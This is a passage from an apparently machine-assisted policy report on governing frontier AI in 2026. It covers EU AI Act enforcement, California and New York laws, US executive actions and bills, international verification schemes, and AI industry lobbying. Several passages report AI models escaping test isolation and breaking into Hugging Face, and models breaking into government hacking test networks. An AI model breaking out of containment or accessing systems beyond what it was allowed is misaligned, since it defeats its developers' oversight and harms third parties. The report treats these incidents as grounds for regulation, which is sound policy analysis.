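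A clear liability rule works best if it exists before the harm. A company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to be careful, and a new law usually doesn't cover accidents that have already happened. But a company can't pay more than it owns. If a company worth $100 billion caused a $1 trillion loss, the victims could recover at most a tenth of it.

### What the EU can already do

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and legislators added rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. The Commission gained the power to enforce those rules on August 2, 2026, more than five years after the proposal.

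The European Commission can now demand documents from a developer. If those aren't enough, it can evaluate the model, using its own staff or outside experts, through remote access or the source code. It can then tell the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. But the Commission can't take a model off the market in the United States, or easily stop a company from using it there.

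The Commission may soon use these powers. The Next Web reported that by mid-October it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July, a few weeks before the Commission could use its enforcement powers.

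Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't cover such incidents. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The exemption doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines that as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. OpenAI and Anthropic intended to test their models in isolation, and the models got out by accident.

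OpenAI has a stronger claim to the exemption than Anthropic, because most of the activity came from a research model it did not plan to release. Anthropic's incidents involved Claude models, including Mythos 5, and the exemption is harder to apply to a model that customers can already use. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines also count a model's life from its first large training run, which suggests the Commission will read its powers broadly.

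If the courts agree with the lawyers, the EU's powers will mostly begin when a model is released. That would be too late for models that a company uses only for its own research, and automated AI research would start with such models.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, about three months after the governor signed it. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, follow it, and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

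The law defines incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so OpenAI may not have had to report the Hugging Face break-in, which injured nobody. The fines are also small. The maximum is $1 million per violation, about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar, but it gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator, and sets fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois passed its own frontier safety bill in 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). Of the three measures, only the Illinois bill requires outside audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

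The California and New York laws require disclosure and set penalties, but neither requires approval before release or creates an emergency power to halt a model. This narrower scope is partly why they came into force much faster than the EU's law. They still give officials information that the federal government has no general power to demand.

### How fast the US government responded in 2026

Federal policy in 2026 is a good test of how quickly a government can add arrangements after a capability has appeared. In April, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had exceptional hacking abilities, and the model became the first to complete AISI's small test network. The table counts weeks from the end of April.

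| Date | Federal step | Weeks after April | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2 | An executive order offers voluntary review before release, lasting up to 30 days | 5 | No |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department applies export controls to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 6 | Yes, for 18 days |
| June 26 | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request | 8 | No |
| Early August | The administration reportedly completes its review framework but doesn't publish it | 14 | No |
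| September 29 | Six companies sign a safety accord | 22 | No |
| December 3 | The White House publishes deadlines for the accord | 31 | No |
| December 31 | Deadline for hiring outside auditors | 35 | No |

The June order, Executive Order 14409, told national security agencies to build a classified test of hacking ability. It also told them to design a process for developers to ask whether an unreleased model was powerful enough to qualify for review, according to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. The order could not have gone much further. Compulsory licensing needs an existing law that allows it or a new one from Congress, and courts would quickly have blocked an attempt without either, according to the legal affairs site Just Security.

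Ten days later the Commerce Department used existing export rules to ban foreign users. Those rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US as an export, so the ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. This was the only binding step in the table and among the fastest. But officials had written no rules for such a case, and Brennan Center (2026) called the ban "chaotic".

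The September accord covers internal controls, staff with the authority to stop models from hacking, independent audits and a board committee to review compliance. Its signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball notes that it came with no means of enforcement. Two weeks earlier, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies had asked Senate leaders for government safety standards and mandatory independent audits, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The audits in the accord are voluntary.

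It took another 65 days to put dates on these promises. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31 each company should have an internal safety team, an outside auditor and a published plan for technical controls. By January 31, 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee. The schedule sets no deadline for the auditors to finish any work. Negotiating access for an evaluator can take one to three months, so the first audit findings are unlikely before spring 2027, about a year after the test network fell.

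The administration could therefore respond within weeks when it only had to ask companies for help or use an existing law, but after 31 weeks it had still not created a general duty to submit to testing. Two days before the White House published the deadlines, AISI had reported that models could break into its hardest network as well.

### Why critics call this licensing

No US company legally needs permission to release a model, and the June order rules out compulsory licensing. But in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner, head of technology policy at the think tank Center for American Progress, argues that companies now need permission in practice. He writes that the administration decides what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it.

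Most of the evidence is from June and July. Having just seen the export ban on its competitor Anthropic, OpenAI agreed without a legal order to limit GPT-5.6, which it had planned to release openly. Chief executive Sam Altman announced the change as "bad news". Twelve days later, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

Conner is a critic of the administration, but the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, reached the same conclusion. Its *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the order as, in practice, an involuntary approval system. Two models are a small sample, and the government's interest in both may have reflected real danger. Still, a company planning its next release would be unwise to assume that the review is optional.

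The arrangement lacks most of what makes a licence fair. A normal licensing law has published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a way to appeal. The administration hasn't published its framework, so, as *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes, outsiders don't know which models it covers or who may read it. They also don't know whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, AISI could lose its pre-release access to American models, which provides much of the best public evidence on their hacking abilities.

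### Three bills in Congress

Congress had been working on a law since the spring. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft in June, and DLA Piper reports that a commission of House Democrats opposed it within hours. Obernolte and Trahan followed the draft with the FRONTIER Act in July. Trahan has since revised that bill without Obernolte's formal support, and two more bills appeared around the start of December. None of these three bills is law. President Trump still opposed federal legislation in September.

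| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Two Democrats and a Republican |
| Regulator | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | Commerce Department |
| Who tests models | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Approval before release | Not required | Required for advanced models | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them |
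| Halting | The government can block dangerous models | The government can block dangerous models | Emergency orders, available almost at once |

Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE AI the strongest of the three. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, which would cover the period that the EU's law may miss. Only SAFE AI directly addresses automated AI research. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, could limit how fast a company's models improve and require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated research. MONITOR comes closest to ordinary licensing, and Hashim and colleagues see it as a formal version of what the administration already does.

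The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes an emergency power to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would lapse after 90 days unless the Commerce Secretary made a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Ignoring an order could cost $10 million a day. These details come from FRONTIER's July version, parts of which may have changed.

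The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed verifier with access to unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* bill (2026), verifiers would propose their own testing methods, and the regulator would revoke a verifier's licence if new technology made those methods obsolete. A verifier would also lose its licence if models it had checked turned out to be unsafe, unless it had found the problem and the company had failed to fix it. This would give verifiers a reason to be strict, but the regulator would still need staff who can tell a good testing method from a bad one.

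The verifier's standard is weaker than it sounds, because the July text counts a model's risk as acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh it. A model with a 5% chance of causing a $1 trillion loss has an expected loss of $50 billion, so it would pass if its expected benefits were $60 billion. A fixed limit on risk, like the one for British nuclear plants, would not let benefits offset a risk above the limit.

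SAFE AI goes furthest on liability, making developers responsible for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face would have had a much clearer claim against OpenAI under such a rule. FRONTIER's July version relied on fines of up to $1 million per violation per day and left ordinary injury law unchanged. It also defined incidents better than California does, because it included any loss of control over a frontier model, whether or not anyone was hurt.

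FRONTIER would start sooner. Its July text gave the regulator 180 days to write the main rules and large developers a year to publish frameworks and hire auditors. If that text had become law on July 1, 2027, the rules would have been due by the end of December 2027 and the frameworks by July 2028. Most of SAFE AI would not take effect for 18 months, which would be after OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher. MONITOR's approvals can't begin until somebody has settled the tests, whatever date the law sets.

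All three bills leave states free to pass stronger laws. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs calls SAFE AI "a floor – not a ceiling". The July version of FRONTIER would have barred states from imposing their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. That clause was aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. Dropping it makes a weak federal law less risky, since states could still fill the gaps.

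### The case against licensing early

Critics of licensing worry that it protects the companies already in the lead. A review that costs $20 million a year would be a small expense for a developer that spends $3 billion a year on AI, but a fifth of the budget for one that spends $100 million. Legislators can exempt small developers, as FRONTIER did by requiring verifiers only for companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. But such an exemption can let a dangerous model escape review if it was cheap to develop. It would be better to base the exemption on a test of what the model can do than on the size of the company, provided that a simple first test is cheap.

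The definitions may also be wrong. FRONTIER's July text covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it lets the regulator raise that number but not lower it. Safety requires the power to lower it, because more efficient training will let equally capable models fall below the threshold. The regulator would have to review the number at least every two years, and any change would take effect at least 180 days after publication.

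The administration reportedly avoids a fixed number by covering models that match or exceed the most advanced ones available. That definition doesn't go out of date, but it lets a model drop out of coverage when a better one appears, even though the older model is no less dangerous. A law could address both problems by listing dangerous abilities and letting the regulator tighten or loosen the tests for them. Congress might have to exempt those updates from some of the procedures that slow US agencies.

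Wrong definitions do less damage in a reporting law than in a licensing law. Reporting a harmless model gives its developer some extra paperwork, but requiring approval for it also keeps users from benefiting while they wait. Governments therefore have good reason to start with reporting, inspection and a temporary power to halt, and to require approval once the tests are good enough. The think tank LawAI has called for a similar set of early powers, including mandatory incident reports, investigations, more information about internal use, and a clear plan for government action. Legislators can still write the approval rules now and have them take effect only when a stated condition is met.

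Politicians might also abuse the power. If a company can't earn anything from a model until officials approve it, the officials can ask for favours in return. The James Madison Institute, which opposes such vetting, fears that a request for safety tests could turn into control over what models may say, as in China. Conner's example is a White House that quietly gives its own party early access to a new model before an election and refuses the other party.

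The US Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic shows that officials can pressure a developer without a licensing law. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk. Congress created such powers mainly to keep government systems free of products that an adversary might sabotage.

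Two courts have since disagreed about parallel designations under different laws. In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

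That reasoning could discourage good safety practice. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to suspend their models, which is itself an ability to influence them. Officials could then treat a control that one law requires as a threat under another.

Supporters of new laws reply that broad powers already exist, so without a narrow power, officials would often rely on a vague one. The June export ban took effect without a public standard or a hearing. FRONTIER's July version would have required written reasons, an expiry date, a hearing and reports to Congress. It would also have been the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

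If one law is the only route, a badly drafted law could leave the government with less power than it has now. Hashim makes that criticism of Anthropic's own draft bill, which would arguably make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Officials can also easily get around the restriction by giving a different reason. The Defense Department based its designation on supply-chain security, so FRONTIER's limits would not have applied to it. The Center for American Progress has a better solution. It would require disclosure and court review whenever the government restricts a model, whatever legal authority it uses.

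## International agreements and mutual inspection

A national law can restrain only the developers within its reach. If the United States alone stopped developing more powerful AI, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). If China stopped too, developers elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years.

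A country that is ahead can pause briefly on its own by using up part of its lead. If it paused for longer, it would lose the lead and the danger would remain, since terrorists who can't use its models could use another country's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said he would like AI to develop more slowly but that it is very hard to make an enforceable agreement with rivals building the same technology. *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (tomsmilton) quotes him and an open letter of July 2026, in which more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that governments' willingness to sign such an agreement can depend on whether they can verify it.

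### A proposed ban on large training runs

Scher, Barnett and colleagues want to postpone superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe, which could take decades. Under their proposed agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition and form its executive council. Other powerful states could join the council later. The agreement would sort training runs by size. The last column below again assumes that an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

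| Operations in the training run | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed | Up to 18 days |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring | 18 days to 5 years |
| Above 10^24 | Banned | More than 5 years |

The limit is strict enough to bar anyone from training another model like China's DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations, though people could keep using existing models.

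Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or their equivalent, outside a monitored data centre. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips, helped by whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips in monitored data centres. Tamper-resistant hardware could later replace some of their visits and allow more kinds of harmless use.

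The coalition would also restrict research on more capable general AI and research that would make cheating easier, with exceptions for specific uses such as self-driving cars. Inspectors would interview researchers and check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

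These restrictions are the most controversial part of the plan, but the limit on chips would soon fail without them. In a year, 16 H100s can perform about 2 × 10^23 operations, a fifth of the ban's threshold. If training efficiency tripled every year, after about 18 months those chips could, in a year, train a model as good as one that takes 10^24 operations today. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of seven.

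Members would put pressure on violators and on countries that refused to join, starting with export controls and sanctions. If those failed, members could disrupt a dangerous project by other means. Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would mean giving up the US lead and some benefits of AI, risk leaking secrets, and create powers that a government could abuse. They also say the political will for it doesn't exist, and suggest starting with smaller steps that build confidence.

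The plan's exemption for existing models is harder to justify than it was in November 2025, when those models were not thought capable of doing much AI research. Scher and colleagues warn that once a model can automate a substantial part of AI research, governments have to control inference as well as training. By August 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude led about a quarter of the company's research and development. An agreement signed in 2027 might therefore need rules on what existing models may do, and inspectors would find compliance with those rules much harder to check.

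### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists four things inspectors would have to establish: that a country described its AI work truthfully, that this work followed the rules, that its known data centres did nothing else, and that it had no hidden ones. The paper proposes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four.

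Baker and colleagues don't estimate how many years each layer would take to build. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives rough times for some of the methods, and the table draws on both sources.

| Layer | What it could reveal | Main weakness | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Which models, data and code the chips used | Hackers have often broken such features | Years, and perhaps new chips |
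| Devices that read traffic between chips | Traffic that doesn't fit the declared work | The best versions need redesigned hardware | Under two years to design and test one version, then installation |
| Power meters and other sensors, with repeat calculations | Work that a data centre didn't declare | Small violations disappear in the margin of error | Years |
| Whistleblower programmes | Anything that staff know about | A state can choose loyal staff | Short |
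| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between their accounts | Some people lie well | Short |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and secret projects | Other countries can't easily check the findings | Already in use |

Governments can start before the slower layers are ready. Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors with access to the data centres could begin counting chips and installing cameras immediately.

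How good the checks need to be depends on the temptation to cheat. Suppose a state would gain G from a secret lead and lose L if others caught it. Cheating doesn't pay if the chance of detection, p, is high enough:

p > G / (G + L)

If a state would gain three times as much from cheating undetected as it would lose from being caught, inspectors need more than a 75% chance of catching a violation to deter it. Baker and colleagues note that a cheater will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to detect. If that is building a hidden data centre, four independent layers of verification, each with a 30% chance of finding it, have a 76% chance together. Real layers are not fully independent, however. For example, a security service that stops employees from talking to inspectors will probably also stop them from becoming whistleblowers.

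The layers that governments could use soonest also depend on AI projects needing many people. OpenAI credited 287 of its own contributors on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 on Gemini. If AI does most of the research, a secret project will need far fewer people, so fewer might reveal it. People would still have to build and maintain the data centres, but they might not know what the chips were doing. Automated AI research could therefore weaken these layers before the technical ones are ready.

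The proposed agreement would also cover smaller projects than Baker and colleagues' methods were designed for, which are those that use thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months would perform about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times Scher and colleagues' limit. Checking everyone who owns more than 16 chips would be much more intrusive, and nobody has shown that it would work. A first agreement that covered only the largest data centres would be easier to verify but would prevent less.

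### What the START treaties show

START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, limited their long-range nuclear weapons and let each inspect the other's bases. Barnett cites the START treaties as evidence that rivals can accept invasive inspection despite deep distrust. The two countries told each other where their nuclear weapons were based, although this information could have helped an enemy choose targets. New START, signed in 2010, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year.

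The comparison with AI fails in several ways. Inspectors could count the warheads that the treaty limited, but counting chips shows only how much computing they could do. Governments owned the missiles, while companies own most AI chips and use them to handle their customers' data. A single hidden training run might also change the balance of power, while a few hidden missiles would hardly have done so because each side kept thousands of warheads.

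An inspection agreement may also take too long to set up. START I took nine years to negotiate and three more to take effect, while OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher in fifteen months. Inspections can also end early, as they did under New START, where they stopped when the pandemic began in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The START treaties show that rivals will let inspectors in when both want a limit, but not that an AI inspectorate could be ready soon or would continue if relations worsened.

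### What must exist before a crisis

Governments could agree on much of a treaty quickly if they were frightened enough, but some parts depend on earlier work. The timings below are rough estimates.

| Part of an agreement | Fastest likely timing in a crisis | What must already exist |
|---|---|---|
| A promise to stop large training runs | Days | Officials in both countries who can reach each other |
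| A text with limits and a joint council | Weeks | A draft that both sides have studied |
| Inspectors in large data centres | Weeks | Lists of the sites and rules for protecting secrets |
| Tracking of new chips | Months | A small number of chip makers |
| Equipment that tells permitted work from banned work | Years | Tested designs and factories to make them |

Lists of data centres are worth exchanging before anyone has much reason to falsify them. Barnett expects that states might stockpile chips if they foresee a ban. Scher and colleagues think large secret government AI sites probably didn't exist in 2025 but could appear as governments realise how much AI matters to their power. Inspectors could later compare a list from 2027 with sales records and satellite images, and would find it much easier to trust than one a government first produced during a crisis.

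Inspection equipment also needs time to be tested against attack. Baker and colleagues recommend building and piloting the devices, then having expert hackers try to defeat them, before manufacturing them in large numbers. In at least one small pilot, AISI, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined tested a way to run safety evaluations without exposing confidential information. Funding has also been small. In 2024, funders granted $4.1 million for one of the leading designs, a secure device that monitors a chip from outside. Replacing four million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, so it would be worth spending far more to find out whether devices added to existing chips could work instead.

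A concentrated chip supply is the one item that governments can't create when they need it, because it would be hard to restore once many countries had their own chip factories.

### Treaties drafted in advance

In 2026 Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, proposed that governments draft AI agreements before a crisis. It argued that governments in a crisis usually turn to arrangements that already exist, because they have little time to invent new ones. Governments could help write a draft without promising to sign it, which would make it easier for them to take part.

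Chatham House sets three conditions for such a draft to be useful. States must already agree on its core, including its scope, main obligations and technical language, and broadly on how to handle violations. The text must be modular, so negotiators can choose the parts that fit the crisis and amend them afterwards. Finally, governments must be ready to enforce it through existing bodies, perhaps alongside new ones.

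Its main example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons. Manufacturers had adopted these gases because they don't damage the ozone layer, but the gases strongly warm the climate. Informal talks let governments explore ideas without committing to official positions. A draft led by the United States was ready years before enough countries supported it, so negotiators already had a text when the politics changed.

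The Kigali Amendment is good evidence that a draft can survive years of waiting, but it was an easier case than AI. It extended the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which nearly every country had joined and which had a fund to help poorer members comply. Companies could also sell substitutes for HFCs. AI has no comparable treaty to amend, and a country that gives up a more capable model may have no substitute for it.

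Chatham House would leave the hardest questions about enforcement and sovereignty until states approve the agreement. That makes sense for many subjects, but an AI treaty depends on inspection. A draft that postpones deciding who may enter a military data centre omits the part most likely to cause a dispute. Negotiators should at least write several versions of the inspection rules, ranging from visits to declared sites to full access, and test them in exercises.

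### Whether a crisis would bring agreement

Some crises have led to rapid cooperation. Baker and colleagues mention the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Seventeen days after the attacks, the UN Security Council ordered all countries to act against the financing of terrorism. In August 1963, ten months after the missile crisis, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water.

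The test ban supports the case for drafting early, since the United States and Britain had proposed a similar text two months before the missile crisis. But even the fear caused by the crisis didn't lead the two sides to agree on inspections, which is largely why the treaty left out underground tests. The crisis helped with the part of the ban that needed no inspectors, but nearly every serious limit on AI would need them.

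Other crises have divided countries. Chatham House notes that the dispute over the origins of COVID-19 increased political division and damaged preparations for the next pandemic. Barnett warns that a war between the United States and China would make even basic diplomacy infeasible, and that each side might then speed up its AI work in the hope of gaining a decisive advantage.

The likely outcome depends mainly on whether either government blames the other. If terrorists used AI to make a virus, or a company's model escaped and attacked systems in both countries, the two governments would face a common threat. If an AI system shut down one country's electricity grid and investigators suspected the other, retaliation would be more likely than a treaty. Hackers can disguise where an attack came from, so the cause might be unclear for weeks.

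Governments therefore can't rely on a crisis to produce an agreement, but a draft takes so little work that it is worth having even if the chance of using it is small. They can improve that chance by agreeing beforehand how to investigate an incident together. Chatham House suggests building rapid-response teams among allies first. Such teams would be quicker to set up, but China would have little reason to believe American allies if they blamed it for an incident, so it would be better to include Chinese experts early.

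### The argument that restraint hands the lead to rivals

Opponents of early restraint argue that safety rules slow a country's AI development while its rivals keep going. Whoever gets the most capable AI first may then gain a lasting military and economic advantage, and could set the rules for everyone else. These opponents conclude that a country that wants safe AI should reach that point before its rivals and regulate afterward.

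*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, August 2025) disputes each step of the argument. It argues that leads don't last, citing a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. It also argues that rules needn't slow innovation much, since clear rules reduce uncertainty and can attract investment, and that racing without safeguards makes everyone less safe, because dangerous abilities spread to criminals and hostile states and developers may release systems they can't control.

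The reply is most convincing as an argument against abandoning inexpensive safeguards, such as incident reports. It is less convincing on the value of a lead, since even a small lead could be decisive if AI starts to improve itself rapidly. The evidence from other industries also concerns rules that changed how companies made their products, so it is of little use in judging an agreement that forbids the most advanced product.

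A country that halted AI development alone would give its rivals a real chance to overtake it. A joint halt would avoid this if each country could detect cheating in time to respond. Even people who expect a race therefore have a reason to fund better verification, because without it their government can only choose between racing and trusting its rivals.

### US-China and UN talks in late 2026

Experts surveyed in mid-2024 for *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, December 2025) wanted more international governance than they expected to get. Of those who answered, 86% thought it desirable to have robust global instruments, such as treaties or UN bodies, by 2030, but only 28% thought it likely. Only about 22 experts, all European, answered this question, so 28% is about six people. The participants also rated UN cooperation well below technical standards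 and other international agreements as a way for countries to work together.

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China since agreed to new talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). In that article, former officials argue that such talks help Washington learn about China's progress and vulnerabilities. The two countries also discussed AI during trade consultations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

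Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, while the Chinese government still calls it AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

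The next exchange was due in November. In October, officials were discussing whether to make AI cooperation an outcome of the two leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). It is unclear what, if anything, came of this. The September announcements committed neither side to limit training, declare its data centres or admit inspectors. But an incident channel is useful even if the talks achieve nothing else, because it could stop either side from mistaking an accident for an attack.

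The UN process includes more countries but has less power. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither can bind a government, and their mandate excludes military AI. Chatham House considers UN meetings too slow for an emergency but useful for agreeing on common language and for the informal talks that a draft treaty needs.

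The US-China dialogue is the better place to begin work on inspection. Barnett suggests that the two governments tell each other where their major AI data centres are and how capable their unreleased models are. It would be easier to start with the locations, which would reveal little because outside researchers can already find many of the largest sites.

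## Keeping companies and officials from becoming too powerful to regulate

A government can add AI rules later only if it can still impose them on companies. Courts and voters must also still be able to restrain the government, or people can't trust it with those rules. AI could make both harder. As AI companies grow, they gain money, votes and expertise, and the economy comes to depend on what they build. Anyone who commands capable AI also needs fewer people's cooperation.

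### How an industry gains political power

Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, describes regulation as a race between officials, who are trying to learn what rules a technology needs, and its makers, who are gaining the power to block those rules. Officials can impose good rules on a familiar technology before the industry grows, but they don't yet know what the good rules for AI are, and they can learn many of its effects on society only by watching people use it. They therefore have to let the industry grow, and by the time they know what to require, it may be strong enough to block them.

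Market power doesn't automatically become political power. Callander argues that politicians respond to groups that can deliver votes, directly or through donations and advertising. An industry's ability to deliver votes depends on how many voters work for it and its suppliers, how much the public likes it, how much it can spend, and whether its voters live in places that decide elections. AI companies have plenty of money but employ few people for their size. Data centres bring the industry into more districts, though often over local objections.

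Companies also know more than officials do about the dangers of their products, and the hope of profit gives them a reason to keep quiet. Callander cites earlier work with Li that found this information becomes harder to extract as competition increases.

Politics can also lock in the technology's direction. The first companies in the market are also the first to lobby, so they can press for standards that suit their own technical approach when a newcomer arrives with a better one. This gives newcomers a reason to copy the leaders, and other approaches go unexplored. Callander is probably too sweeping in seeing nothing good in this lock-in. Many current models reason in text that people can read, and a standard that preserved this might be worth some lost innovation, even if the leading companies wanted it for selfish reasons.

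Callander's main remedy is to give an independent agency authority over AI early. Most laws need 60 of the 100 votes in the US Senate, so an industry backed by only a narrow majority couldn't easily get the agency's powers repealed. He suggests that finance might look different if Congress had created its consumer protection bureau before the misconduct of the 2000s instead of after it. But in February 2025 a new administration told that bureau's staff to stop nearly all their work, without a vote in Congress. An AI agency would also need protection from presidents, such as duties that outsiders can ask a court to enforce.

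He also suggests keeping the sources of political power in separate companies, so that the firms with the most money don't own the parts of the industry with the most jobs or the most popular products. Governments could do this much more easily before the companies merge. xAI already belongs to SpaceX, which has large government contracts.

### The November 2026 elections

Recent elections are the best evidence that the AI industry has not yet become too powerful to regulate. Two networks of super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns, fought each other over AI policy. One, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other,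 Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards.

The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive general election race was $4.8 million, for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost. On the same day, voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger over data centres helped Democrats win. The groups spending on the election had expected some of this, and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found them changing tactics before the vote.

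The cryptocurrency industry also did badly. Callander had called it an "alarming example" because it turned its companies' enormous market value into the largest political contributions of 2024. White (2026) reports in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that about half of the $154.5 million the industry's main political network spent in 2026 went to candidates who lost. White notes that such a group gets much of its influence from lawmakers' fear of it, and that repeated defeats reduce that fear.

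Some of this had little to do with AI. Democrats won both houses by wide margins, and most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Both can be true, since a voter may care about AI without changing which party they vote for.

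The industry groups also spent less than their opponents, although according to Stan, Leading the Future still had just over $20 million left at the end of the campaign. In *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026) counts $27.9 million in spending by the industry groups and $44.4 million by groups that favour safety rules or oppose the industry on populist grounds. Some of that $44.4 million came from another frontier developer, so the elections don't show that AI companies' money is harmless. The elections fit Callander's hope that a divided industry would be too weak to overwhelm the political system. That protection would disappear if the companies settled their differences, perhaps by agreeing on a weak federal law.

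The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future, the industry's network, spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and was no friendlier to the industry.

In Congress, the AI bills grew stronger between summer and December, but none has become law. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that in September the Speaker of the House ruled out action before the election and President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "hoax". Trump can still veto any bill the new Congress passes in 2027. Callander's theory is about who controls policy, and on that measure the industry has lost elections but has not yet been subject to a federal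 law it opposed.

### When the economy depends on AI

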